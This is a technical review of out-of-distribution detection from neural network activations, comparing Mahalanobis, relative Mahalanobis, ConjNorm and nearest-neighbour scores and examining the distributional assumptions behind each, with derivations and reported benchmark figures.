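# Distributional assumptions in out-of-distribution detection from neural network activations

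## What an activation-based detector computes and where assumptions enter

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier needs OOD detection because it assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows none of them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model for certain types of skin lesion that receives pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, once it is in clinical use.

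Many detectors leave the trained network unchanged and work on its activations, the vector of numbers that an internal layer computes for one input. Some fit a named distribution to these vectors, usually a Gaussian. Others are said to assume no distribution, but whether that is true depends on each step of the detector's computation.

### From an image to a decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that uses a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, the network represents each photograph as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The detector divides this vector by its length, so that only the direction remains, and compares it with the vectors of the training images, normalised in the same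 way. The score is the distance to the k-th closest training vector, with k = 1,000 in the ImageNet experiments. Other detectors also reduce the vector to one number, but with a different formula. A Mahalanobis score, for instance, measures the distance from a mean and rescales it so that directions in which the data vary little count for more.

The detector flags any new image whose score lies past a threshold. To set the threshold, an engineer runs a batch of ID images through the same steps and chooses the value that puts 95% of their scores on the accepted side. These images should be held out from training, because a training image is its own nearest neighbour in the store and the network has already adapted to it. Setting the threshold takes no OOD images, which Sun and colleagues count among the method's advantages. The detector will flag about one ID image in twenty even if everything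 works as intended.

Papers differ on the sign of the score, but this doesn't affect the decisions. Sun and colleagues negate the distance, so a high score means ID. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a benchmark for image classifiers, a high score means OOD.

### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers score held-out ID images and images from a dataset whose classes are absent from the training data, then measure how well the scores separate the two groups. They usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random ID input ranks as more normal than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring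 or taking the logarithm of a positive score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at that threshold, so lower is better. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which is easy to misread because "positive" here means ID. A false positive is therefore an OOD input accepted as ID, rather than an ID input flagged as OOD, an error whose rate the threshold fixes at 5%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the measure this way, and so do Sun and colleagues.

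Other papers treat OOD as the positive class, so the same abbreviation refers to the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in use, sometimes without a definition. The paper on the first edition of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ID samples as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD samples as positive in a later edition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, also counts clean inputs that are flagged. It sets its threshold using the anomalies' scores, which are unavailable when setting up a detector for unknown anomalies.

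The choice of threshold can reverse which detector looks better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated scores for several hypothetical detectors, including two with the same AUROC of 84.68%. When thresholds are set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the first detector accepts 46% of OOD inputs and the second 80%. When thresholds are set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the first flags 61% of ID inputs and the second 46%. Detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at a given threshold.

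Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, meaning it flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs, and that one input in a hundred is OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about one in seven flagged inputs is OOD.

### The best possible score

Imagine someone who knew both distributions exactly: p_in(z), the density of the activation vector z for ID inputs, and p_out(z), its density for OOD inputs. The distribution behind p_out is the out-distribution. For this person the problem has a solution, which Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. At any permitted false-alarm rate, no detector catches a larger share of OOD inputs than one that flags z when the likelihood ratio p_in(z)/p_out(z) falls below a threshold t. (Many papers write the fraction upside down and flag high values.)

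*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a version of the proof, which compares the likelihood-ratio detector with any rival that has no more false alarms. The two detectors can differ only on vectors that one flags and the other accepts. In the region that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags, p_in/p_out is below t, so each unit of false-alarm probability comes with more than 1/t units of detection probability. In the region that only the rival flags, the ratio is at least t, so each unit comes with at most 1/t. Since the rival also has no more false alarms in its region than the likelihood-ratio detector has in the other, it cannot detect more overall.

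Because this holds at every false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio has the highest possible receiver operating characteristic curve. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that it therefore optimises both the AUROC and the false positive rate at 95%. Bayes' rule gives the same ranking. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, the probability that a given input is OOD equals 1/(1 + ((1−α)/α) · p_in(z)/p_out(z)), which rises as the ratio falls. The share α affects where the threshold should lie but not the order of the inputs.

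The ratio contains no labels and no prediction error, so the best OOD detector may be poor at predicting the classifier's mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on images with about fifty human labels each, once by OOD detection and once by how well they found errors that a better model would have avoided. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, and 0.04 for far-OOD images, which barely resemble them.

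In practice, the training set gives the detector's designer plenty of ID activations but no information about p_out. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the Neyman-Pearson result for activation vectors. The out-distribution would have to represent every kind of object missing from the training data, so the paper uses a substitute built from auxiliary outlier images.

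Even unlimited ID data would not identify the best detector, because that also depends on the OOD distribution. The Neyman-Pearson result covers a test between two fully specified distributions, and *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) notes that no single detector is the most powerful against a whole family of alternatives. For example, suppose each input is a single number, with ID inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The best detector flags the values furthest from zero if σ is greater than 1, and those closest to zero if σ is less than 1. ID samples provide no information about σ, so they cannot determine which ranking to use.

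### Outliers and OOD inputs

The case of small σ comes from *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022), which uses it to distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection. An outlier is improbable under one distribution, so p_in alone is enough to define it. An OOD input comes from a different distribution and may still be probable under p_in.

With σ = 0.1, nearly all OOD values lie within 0.3 of zero, where ID values are densest. A detector that flags low density, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, flags values more than 1.96 from zero and so catches practically no OOD inputs. Its AUROC is about 0.06, far worse than chance. The likelihood ratio reverses the ranking and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. At the same false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags values within about 0.06 of zero and catches 47% of OOD inputs.

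An input can also be an outlier and still be ID. A photograph of a dog taken from directly below at dusk may be unlike nearly every other dog in the training set and still come from the same distribution. An outlier detector should flag it, but for an OOD detector, flagging it is a false alarm. When an OOD detector uses a density or distance score, the 5% of ID inputs past the threshold, which are its false alarms, will tend to be outliers of this kind.

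In high dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the densest point of a distribution. Zhang and Wischik note that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell around the mean. With 2,048 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, the shell has a radius of about 45 and a thickness of roughly one, so a vector at the mean has the highest density but is far from nearly all samples.

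A more practical difference between outlier detection and OOD detection is when the unusual inputs become available. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes outlier detection as work on a dataset that already contains the outliers, as in data cleaning. An OOD detector receives the inputs it must detect only after its designer has fixed the score and the threshold.

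### Four places where an assumption can enter

The data do not determine the best score, so choosing one requires assumptions. These can concern the shape of the ID activations, the region where OOD inputs fall, and the relation between the calibration data and the data encountered in use. The choice of layer, scaling and distance can also introduce assumptions.

Assumptions about shape apply to p_in. Even 1.2 million vectors are a sparse sample of a 2,048-dimensional space, so parametric methods make p_in easier to estimate by assuming a family of distributions with a fixed set of parameters, such as the means and covariances of Gaussians. A k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score like that of Sun and colleagues is non-parametric because it uses the stored vectors without assuming a family.

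Without p_out, detectors rely on assumptions about where OOD inputs fall. Sun and colleagues write that distance-based methods assume OOD samples are "relatively far away" from the ID data. Zhang and colleagues include a similar condition in their formal definition, which counts a distribution as OOD only if almost all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. Zhang and Wischik's narrow Gaussian would not qualify. However, that definition applies to images and their labels, while a detector works on activations, and a network can map two disjoint sets of images to overlapping sets of vectors.

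The choice of layer, scaling and distance determines which differences between inputs can affect the score. If a layer maps two images to the same vector, no score computed from that layer can distinguish them. Scaling matters because Euclidean distance depends on differences in both direction and length. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's unnormalised activations, and they call normalisation critical to their method. Dividing each vector by its length assumes that direction carries the useful signal, or at least that including length in this distance does more harm than good.

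Finally, the threshold transfers from the calibration images to new ones only under an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new ID inputs together would not change their joint distribution. A new camera or a change of season can break it. Zhang and colleagues include such cases in their benchmark, for instance blurred photographs of animals from the training classes. They count these as ID because the label is still a known class, although strictly the blurred photographs come from a different distribution. A threshold set on sharp photographs may flag far more than 5% of them. Zhang and colleagues report that accepting such images while rejecting new classes is a significant challenge for every current approach.

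Methods described as assumption-free usually avoid only assumptions about the shape of the ID activations. Sun and colleagues call their KNN detector "distributional assumption free" because it imposes no distribution on the feature space (the space of activations). Lu and colleagues say that NPOS, which synthesises outliers for training, "avoids distributional assumptions" because it selects samples at the boundary of the ID data by non-parametric density estimation. This selection does not assume a Gaussian, but building outliers from boundary samples still assumes something about where OOD inputs fall. The KNN detector also makes assumptions, since it treats distant vectors as OOD, discards vector length, and relies on calibration images that resemble future ID images.

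## Giving the activations an explicit distribution

A parametric detector assumes a form for p_in, for instance that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian. The main argument for stating this assumption is that anyone can check it against the training activations and change it where it fails. Researchers have done this repeatedly with the Mahalanobis score, the best-known detector of this kind.

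### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the activations z of each class c as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. They estimate μ_c by averaging the training activations of class c. For Σ, they subtract from each training activation the mean of its class and average the products (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over the whole training set. Under this model, the log density of class c is

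log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of coordinates in z. The last two terms are the same for every class and every input, so they don't affect the ranking. The first contains the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues take the smallest D_c over all classes and negate it, so that a high score means ID. If each class had its own covariance, log det Σ would also differ between classes, and the distance alone would no longer determine the density.

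A two-dimensional case shows the effect of Σ⁻¹. Suppose a single class is Gaussian with its mean at the origin and independent coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is then x² + y²/0.01, so a shift of one unit from the mean adds 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The point (2, 0) is farther from the mean than (0, 0.5) in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 25. If the detector's threshold is 5.99, which 95% of inputs from this Gaussian fall below, it accepts the first point and flags the second. This helps if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in directions where ID inputs barely vary. But if an OOD input differs only along the first axis, the detector doesn't flag it unless it is almost 2.5 units from the mean.

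In one test, Lee and colleagues used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's highest class probability. Two additions that aren't part of the Gaussian derivation raised the figure to 96.4%: a small change to each image that lowers its distance, and a weighted sum of scores from several layers.

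Lee and colleagues suggest that the activations "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians because this model leads to the same kind of classifier as the network's own last layer. Multiplying out D_c gives a term, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, that is the same for every class and so cancels from the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, like the class scores that a softmax classifier turns into probabilities.

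The reverse inference fails because many other distributions also give a softmax classifier. For any positive function h(z) such that the class densities p(z | c) ∝ h(z) exp(w_c · z) exist, h cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving a softmax. We therefore can't infer h from the classifier's probabilities, even though h partly determines how fast the density falls away from the training data. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest D_c was about as accurate as the softmax. This result has the same limitation, because classification only compares classes with each other.

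### Estimating the covariance

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes keeps the number of parameters manageable. A covariance matrix for the 2,048-dimensional activations of a ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ImageNet-1k has roughly 1,200 images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from so few vectors has no inverse, because the vectors don't vary at all in hundreds of directions. A Mahalanobis distance with a separate, unmodified covariance for each class would therefore be undefined.

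Even when the inverse exists, it can be unreliable. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) demonstrates this by drawing training and test vectors from the same standard Gaussian, fitting a Gaussian to the training vectors and comparing the two groups' distances. In theory, with n training vectors of dimension d, the average squared distance is d for the training vectors and about d·n/(n − d − 2) for new ones. With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, close to the size of ResNet-101 activations and of one CIFAR-10 class, these averages are 2,000 and about 3,340. New ID inputs therefore seem much further away than training inputs, purely because of estimation error. In the simulation, OOD inputs had to lie at a distance of more than 62 to be detected. With 20,000 training vectors, this threshold fell to 50.

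Maciejewski and colleagues then simulated OOD inputs by shifting the mean. A shift of 8 units adds 64 to the average squared distance, but squared distances have a standard deviation of about 63 among ID inputs even when the true covariance is known. With 5,000 training vectors, the distance could not be used to separate ID from OOD inputs. A shift of 32 adds 1,024, which was enough that the estimation error no longer mattered. This may help explain why Mahalanobis scores often do well on far-OOD images and poorly on near-OOD ones.

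With a shared covariance, all 1.2 million ImageNet activations are used to estimate one matrix, and the same formula gives an inflation well below 1%. Pooling doesn't help if the total is still small. In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 vectors each in 2,000 dimensions, the shared-covariance score had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC above 80%.

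A diagonal covariance needs even less data because it has only one variance per coordinate, but it assumes that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR images and found that none was best on every benchmark. On some benchmarks, plain Euclidean distance beat the Mahalanobis scores. An estimator designed to resist outliers widened the gap between training and test distances. These remedies for scarce data also rest on assumptions, and how well they work depends on the dataset.

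### Subtracting a background distribution

Estimation error isn't the only reason the score struggles with near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the squared distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of Σ, the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary. If λ_i is the variance along direction i and l_i is the displacement from the class mean along it, then

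D(z) = Σ_i l_i²/λ_i.

They applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly further from the class means than ID images. In the remaining directions the two groups had similar distances, but these directions contributed a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

Ren and colleagues remove this part by fitting a second Gaussian to all training activations, ignoring their labels. It has mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0. If D_0 is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is the smallest value over all classes of

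RMD_c(z) = D_c(z) − D_0(z).

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian have nearly the same mean and variance, so their contributions cancel. Directions that separate the classes have a larger variance in Σ_0 than in Σ, so they still affect the score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this cancellation raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. In a simulation where only one direction distinguished OOD inputs, the AUROC rose from 83% to 100%.

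Apart from a constant, the relative score equals −2 times the log of the likelihood ratio p_c(z)/p_0(z). The background density p_0 takes the place of p_out in the Neyman-Pearson ratio, although Ren and colleagues fit it to ID data only. This substitution adds the assumption that OOD inputs vary like the training data as a whole in the directions that don't separate the classes.

How much the subtraction helps depends on the network. For a BERT model not trained on the ID task, it raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope user requests from 75% to 92%. After the model was fine-tuned on the task, the plain Mahalanobis score reached 97.9% and the relative score 97.6%. The plain score was also slightly better for a fine-tuned vision transformer on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 (94.4% against 93.1%). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that carry no information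 about the classes, which leaves little for the background term to correct. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, however, the relative score was still much better after fine-tuning (72% against 56%).

A more recent approach changes the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that in near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this adjustment raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

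### The choice of a Gaussian

All these scores use Gaussian distributions. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fit a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of a language model. They argue that a Gaussian "makes the fewest assumptions" because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Entropy measures how spread out, and so unpredictable, a distribution is.

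The mathematical premise, that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any density with a given mean and covariance, is correct. Let g be the Gaussian density and q any other density with the same mean and covariance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence ∫ q log(q/g) is never negative, so the entropy of q, −∫ q log q, is at most −∫ q log g. Because log g is quadratic in z, its average depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is the same under q and g. The entropy of q is therefore at most −∫ g log g, the entropy of the Gaussian.

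A high-entropy distribution can still make strong assumptions, though. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and variance of a quantity, and it implies that at most 4% of the values lie five or more standard deviations from the mean. Assuming that the quantity is Gaussian lowers this to fewer than one in a million. The difference matters for OOD detection because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution.

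The argument also assumes that only the mean and covariance are known. A designer with a million activations can also measure how their lengths vary or how heavy their tails are, and adding such a measurement as a constraint generally gives a different maximum-entropy distribution. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. For a positive quantity, a Gaussian distribution over its logarithm is also a maximum-entropy choice, and it implies that the quantity itself has a skewed distribution.

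A better reason to use a Gaussian is that it worked well in Li and colleagues' comparisons. They used pairs of sentences that differ minimally, one acceptable and one not, and counted how often the unacceptable sentence had the lower density. A single Gaussian with a full covariance, fitted to 1,000 sentences, was right for 83.0% of pairs. A diagonal covariance, which ignores correlations between coordinates, reduced accuracy to 75.5%. Mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians scored between 82.7% and 84.9%, and one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around the data, reached at most 73.8%. In this test, modelling the correlations improved accuracy much more than allowing a more flexible shape.

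Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, search for a suitable distribution instead of assuming a Gaussian. They start from the exponential family, which includes Gaussian and gamma distributions. Its regular members have densities of the form

p(z | c) = exp(−d_φ(z, μ_c) − g_φ(z)),

where φ is a convex function and d_φ is its Bregman divergence,

d_φ(z, μ) = φ(z) − φ(μ) − (z − μ) · ∇φ(μ).

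The divergence is the height of φ at z above its tangent plane at μ. If φ is half the squared length of z, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance, and other quadratic functions give Mahalanobis distances. ConjNorm uses φ(z) = ½‖z‖_q², where ‖z‖_q is computed by raising each coordinate's absolute value to the power q, summing the results, and taking the q-th root. The designer chooses a number p greater than 1 and sets q = p/(p − 1).

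Setting p = 2 gives a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. On CIFAR data, the lowest FPR95 was between p = 2 and p = 3, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of the limits of Gaussian assumptions. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ConjNorm averaged an FPR95 of 28.3%, compared with 55.4% for the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet with a MobileNetV2 network, the averages were 37.0% and 63.6%, although the Mahalanobis score did better on one of the four OOD datasets, which consists of photographs of places.

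These results show that other shapes can outperform the Gaussian, but the theory behind ConjNorm has a gap. Peng and colleagues drop g_φ(z) as a constant, which is justified for a Gaussian with a fixed covariance but not in general. For example, the exponential distribution with mean μ has density (1/μ)exp(−x/μ), which is highest at zero. Its Bregman divergence, x/μ − log(x/μ) − 1, is lowest at x = μ and grows without limit as x approaches zero. Without g_φ, a detector would score the most probable values as the most anomalous. ConjNorm still defines a density, because it divides exp(−d_φ) by an estimate of its integral, but that density no longer belongs to the family in the theorem. The method remains parametric, with a wider choice of shapes but an extra parameter, p, and choosing p from an FPR95 curve requires OOD images.

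### Testing the Gaussian on real activations

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests the Mahalanobis score's assumptions most thoroughly. It starts with two ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate of which was worse at detecting OOD images with this score. SwinV2-B-In21k has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet but had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images that contain no ImageNet classes. ViT-B16-In21k-augreg has 84.5% accuracy and had an FPR95 of 31.3%. Müller and Hein suspected that the score's two assumptions, Gaussian classes and a shared covariance, held for the ViT but failed for the SwinV2.

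The first test uses the lengths of the activation vectors, which should vary little if the activations lie in the thin shell of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the covariance and μ_i the coordinates of the mean along the corresponding eigenvectors. The squared length of a Gaussian vector then has mean Σ_i(λ_i + μ_i²) and variance Σ_i(2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i). For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, these are d and 2d. SwinV2-B's activations have d = 1,024, so under a standard Gaussian their squared length would have mean 1,024 and standard deviation about 45, and their length would be about 32 ± 0.7.

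Real activations have unequal variances across directions, and if a few directions dominate, their lengths can vary more than they would with equal variances. Müller and Hein therefore drew vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the training activations. The simulated lengths stayed close to their averages, while the real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. In the augreg model, the real lengths were roughly what would be expected from a Gaussian.

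A second test uses quantile-quantile (QQ) plots. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each activation, took the component along one direction and divided it by its standard deviation. They then plotted the sorted values against the values expected from a standard Gaussian. If the activations were Gaussian, the points should lie close to a straight diagonal line. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, the ends of the plot bent far from the diagonal in all three directions shown, because extreme values were more common than a Gaussian predicts. The augreg model stayed close to the line.

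To test whether the classes share a covariance, they divided each class's variance in a given direction by the shared variance, subtracted 1, squared the result, and averaged over directions and classes. For class c, the average over directions is (2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²)/(d(d + 2)), where A = Σ^(−½)(Σ_c − Σ)Σ^(−½), Σ_c is the class covariance, Σ is the shared covariance, and d is the number of dimensions. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, and the square root of this gives a typical departure from the shared variance of about 50%. The augreg model scored 0.05, or about 22%. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, sampling error from 1,200 images per class would produce a score of only about 0.002, so the shared covariance is inexact even in the model that fits best.

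Differences in length can cause both problems. Suppose half of a class's centred activations come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and half from one with standard deviation 1.5. The mixture's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 4.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If one class has longer activations than another, its variance will also tend to be larger in every direction.

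Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every activation by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the activations of test inputs. Sun and colleagues had already done this for their nearest-neighbour detector. Normalization moved the QQ plots closer to the diagonal and reduced SwinV2-B's variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12, while the augreg model's stayed at 0.05. The ID images that the SwinV2-B detector wrongly flagged also came from more classes, 728 of the 1,000 instead of 634. With about 50 test images per class, the false alarms would come from roughly 900 classes if every image were equally likely to be flagged, so some classes were still flagged disproportionately often.

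Normalisation reduced SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score for 41 of them and reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions were augreg models, whose FPR95 rose by almost three points, and the third was a ResNet-50. Normalisation also improved the relative Mahalanobis score for 39 models, reducing its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

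### Whether better fit causes better detection

These results support making distributional assumptions explicit, since testing the Gaussian assumption led to a simple change, normalisation, that helped nearly every model. Müller and Hein attribute the gain to a better fit. But normalisation also moves the OOD activations, which are not used in the fit, so the gain could have another cause.

One of their own experiments shows how large this other effect can be. They multiplied the SwinV2-B activations of the OOD images by a factor α and left the ID activations and the fitted Gaussians unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD image at α = 2 and accepted every one from about α = 0.5 down to α = 0, where all the scaled activations are the zero vector. The FPR95 thus ranged from 0% to 100% with no change in the fit.

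The thin shell also explains why the detector can accept the zero vector as ID. Under the Gaussian model, a typical ID activation has a squared distance of about d, or 1,024, from its class mean. The zero vector's squared distance from the mean of class c is μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, and the detector accepts it if this value is below the threshold for any class. Plain black images and other simple synthetic inputs often produce short activations, which would explain why the unnormalised detector misses them. With SwinV2-B, it failed 10 of 17 such tests before normalisation and none after. Dividing by length prevents these failures whether or not it makes the activations closer to Gaussian.

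Among individual models, a better fit doesn't consistently go with better detection either. The following table gives the variance deviation and the FPR95 on NINCO for six of the models Müller and Hein tested.

| Model | Deviation, original | Deviation, normalised | FPR95, original | FPR95, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B16-In21k-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
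| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| EVA02-B14-In21k | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B-In21k | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| SwinV2-B-In21k | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |

Without normalisation, ConvNeXtV2-B has almost as large a deviation as SwinV2-B but a slightly lower FPR95 than the augreg model. After normalisation, it has the largest deviation in the table and the lowest FPR95. Across the eleven models for which Müller and Hein report both measures, the rank correlation between deviation and FPR95 before normalisation is only about 0.07.

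The changes agree somewhat better with their explanation. Models whose deviation fell more tended to have a larger drop in FPR95, with a rank correlation of about 0.45, although eleven models are too few to exclude chance. The two augreg variants share an architecture and a pretrained starting point and differ only in fine-tuning. The augreg2 version is slightly more accurate, but its activation lengths vary much more and its FPR95 is more than twice as high. Fine-tuning could also have changed other properties of the activations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fit.

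The deviation is also an incomplete measure of fit because it covers the shared covariance but ignores the shape of the tails. In the augreg model, normalisation left the deviation unchanged but made detection worse, which suggests that vector length carried some useful information there.

A more direct test would be to improve the fit without normalising, for instance by fitting a heavier-tailed distribution to the original activations. If fit were the main cause, detection should improve by a similar amount. Ren and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, replacing the class Gaussians with a normalising flow, a neural network that can represent many shapes of density. The AUROC rose from 74.9% to 76.1%. Keeping the Gaussians and subtracting the background raised it to 81.0%, while the flow with its own background term reached 78.3%. In that experiment, using a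 more flexible model of the ID data helped much less than subtracting a background from the Gaussians.

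## Nearest neighbours and the claim to need no distribution

Müller and Hein changed the activations because a Gaussian fitted them poorly. Three years earlier, Sun and colleagues had dropped the Gaussian assumption. They tested the activations of each class with the Henze-Zirkler test, which compares a sample's characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its density) with a Gaussian's. The test rejected normality at the 5% significance level.

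The Gaussian model is therefore not exactly right, but the test doesn't show that the error is large enough to affect detection. With thousands of vectors, a test can reject normality because of departures too small to affect detection.

Their KNN detector instead scores a new image by r_k(z), the distance from its normalised activation z to the k-th closest of the stored training activations z_i. For vectors of length 1, ‖z − z_i‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the detector ranks images by the angle between z and its k-th closest training activation. The score uses no mean, covariance or class label. The detector also works almost as well with a small sample of the training set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet activations and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

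### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared KNN with the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and five OOD datasets. They report an average FPR95 of 30.77% for KNN (29.15% in another version of the paper) and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score had the lower FPR95 on three of the five datasets: SVHN house numbers (9.2% against 24.5% for KNN), iSUN scenes (6.0% against 25.6%) and Textures (23.2% against 27.6%). KNN had the better average because the Mahalanobis score did much worse on the other two, LSUN (67.7% against 25.3%) and Places365 (83.5% against 50.9%).

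The gap was larger on ImageNet. With a standard ResNet-50, KNN averaged 53.97% and the Mahalanobis score 87.43%. Supervised contrastive training trains a network to give images of the same class similar directions and images of different classes dissimilar ones. With this training, KNN averaged 38.47% and SSD+, a Gaussian score that also uses the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 63.24%. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak Gaussian result to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make a Gaussian for each class less plausible. KNN also did better on all four OOD datasets with a vision transformer, averaging 38.0% against 63.2%.

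KNN beat the Gaussian but wasn't the best score on every kind of image. On the ordinary ResNet-50, its average depended heavily on Textures, where it reached 11.8%. On the other three datasets it averaged 68.0%, worse than the 60.0% averaged by the energy score, which uses only the classifier's class scores.

### From neighbour distance to density

The argument that KNN needs no distribution is based on density estimation. Normalised activations with m coordinates lie on the surface of a unit sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions. The region of the surface within a small distance r of z has area about c_b r^(m−1), where c_b is a constant. If p_in barely changes within that region, an ID activation falls there with probability about p_in(z) c_b r^(m−1).

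Now widen the ball around z until it reaches the k-th stored vector. It then contains k of the n training activations, a share of k/n. Setting this share equal to the probability and solving for the density gives

p̂_in(z) = k / (c_b n r_k(z)^(m−1)).

The estimate falls as r_k grows, so ranking inputs by neighbour distance is the same as ranking them by estimated density. As n increases, the estimate approaches the true density if k also increases but k/n shrinks to zero. This holds for a very wide range of densities, whereas a Gaussian estimate converges to the true density only if that density is Gaussian.

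However, the guarantee is of little use at realistic sample sizes. With m = 2,048, increasing the distance by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million. If the activations were spread over all 2,047 dimensions of the sphere, halving the radius at a fixed k would require 2^2047 times as many training images. KNN can work with 1.2 million images only because real activations concentrate in far fewer dimensions, which is a property of the network and not of the estimator.

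The derivation also assumes that the density is constant within the ball containing the k nearest neighbours, which is unlikely for k = 1,000 on ImageNet. Each class has roughly 1,200 training images, so the ball may have to cover most of a class. In this setting, r_k probably behaves more like a distance to the bulk of the nearest class than a local density estimate.

### The theorem and its out-distribution

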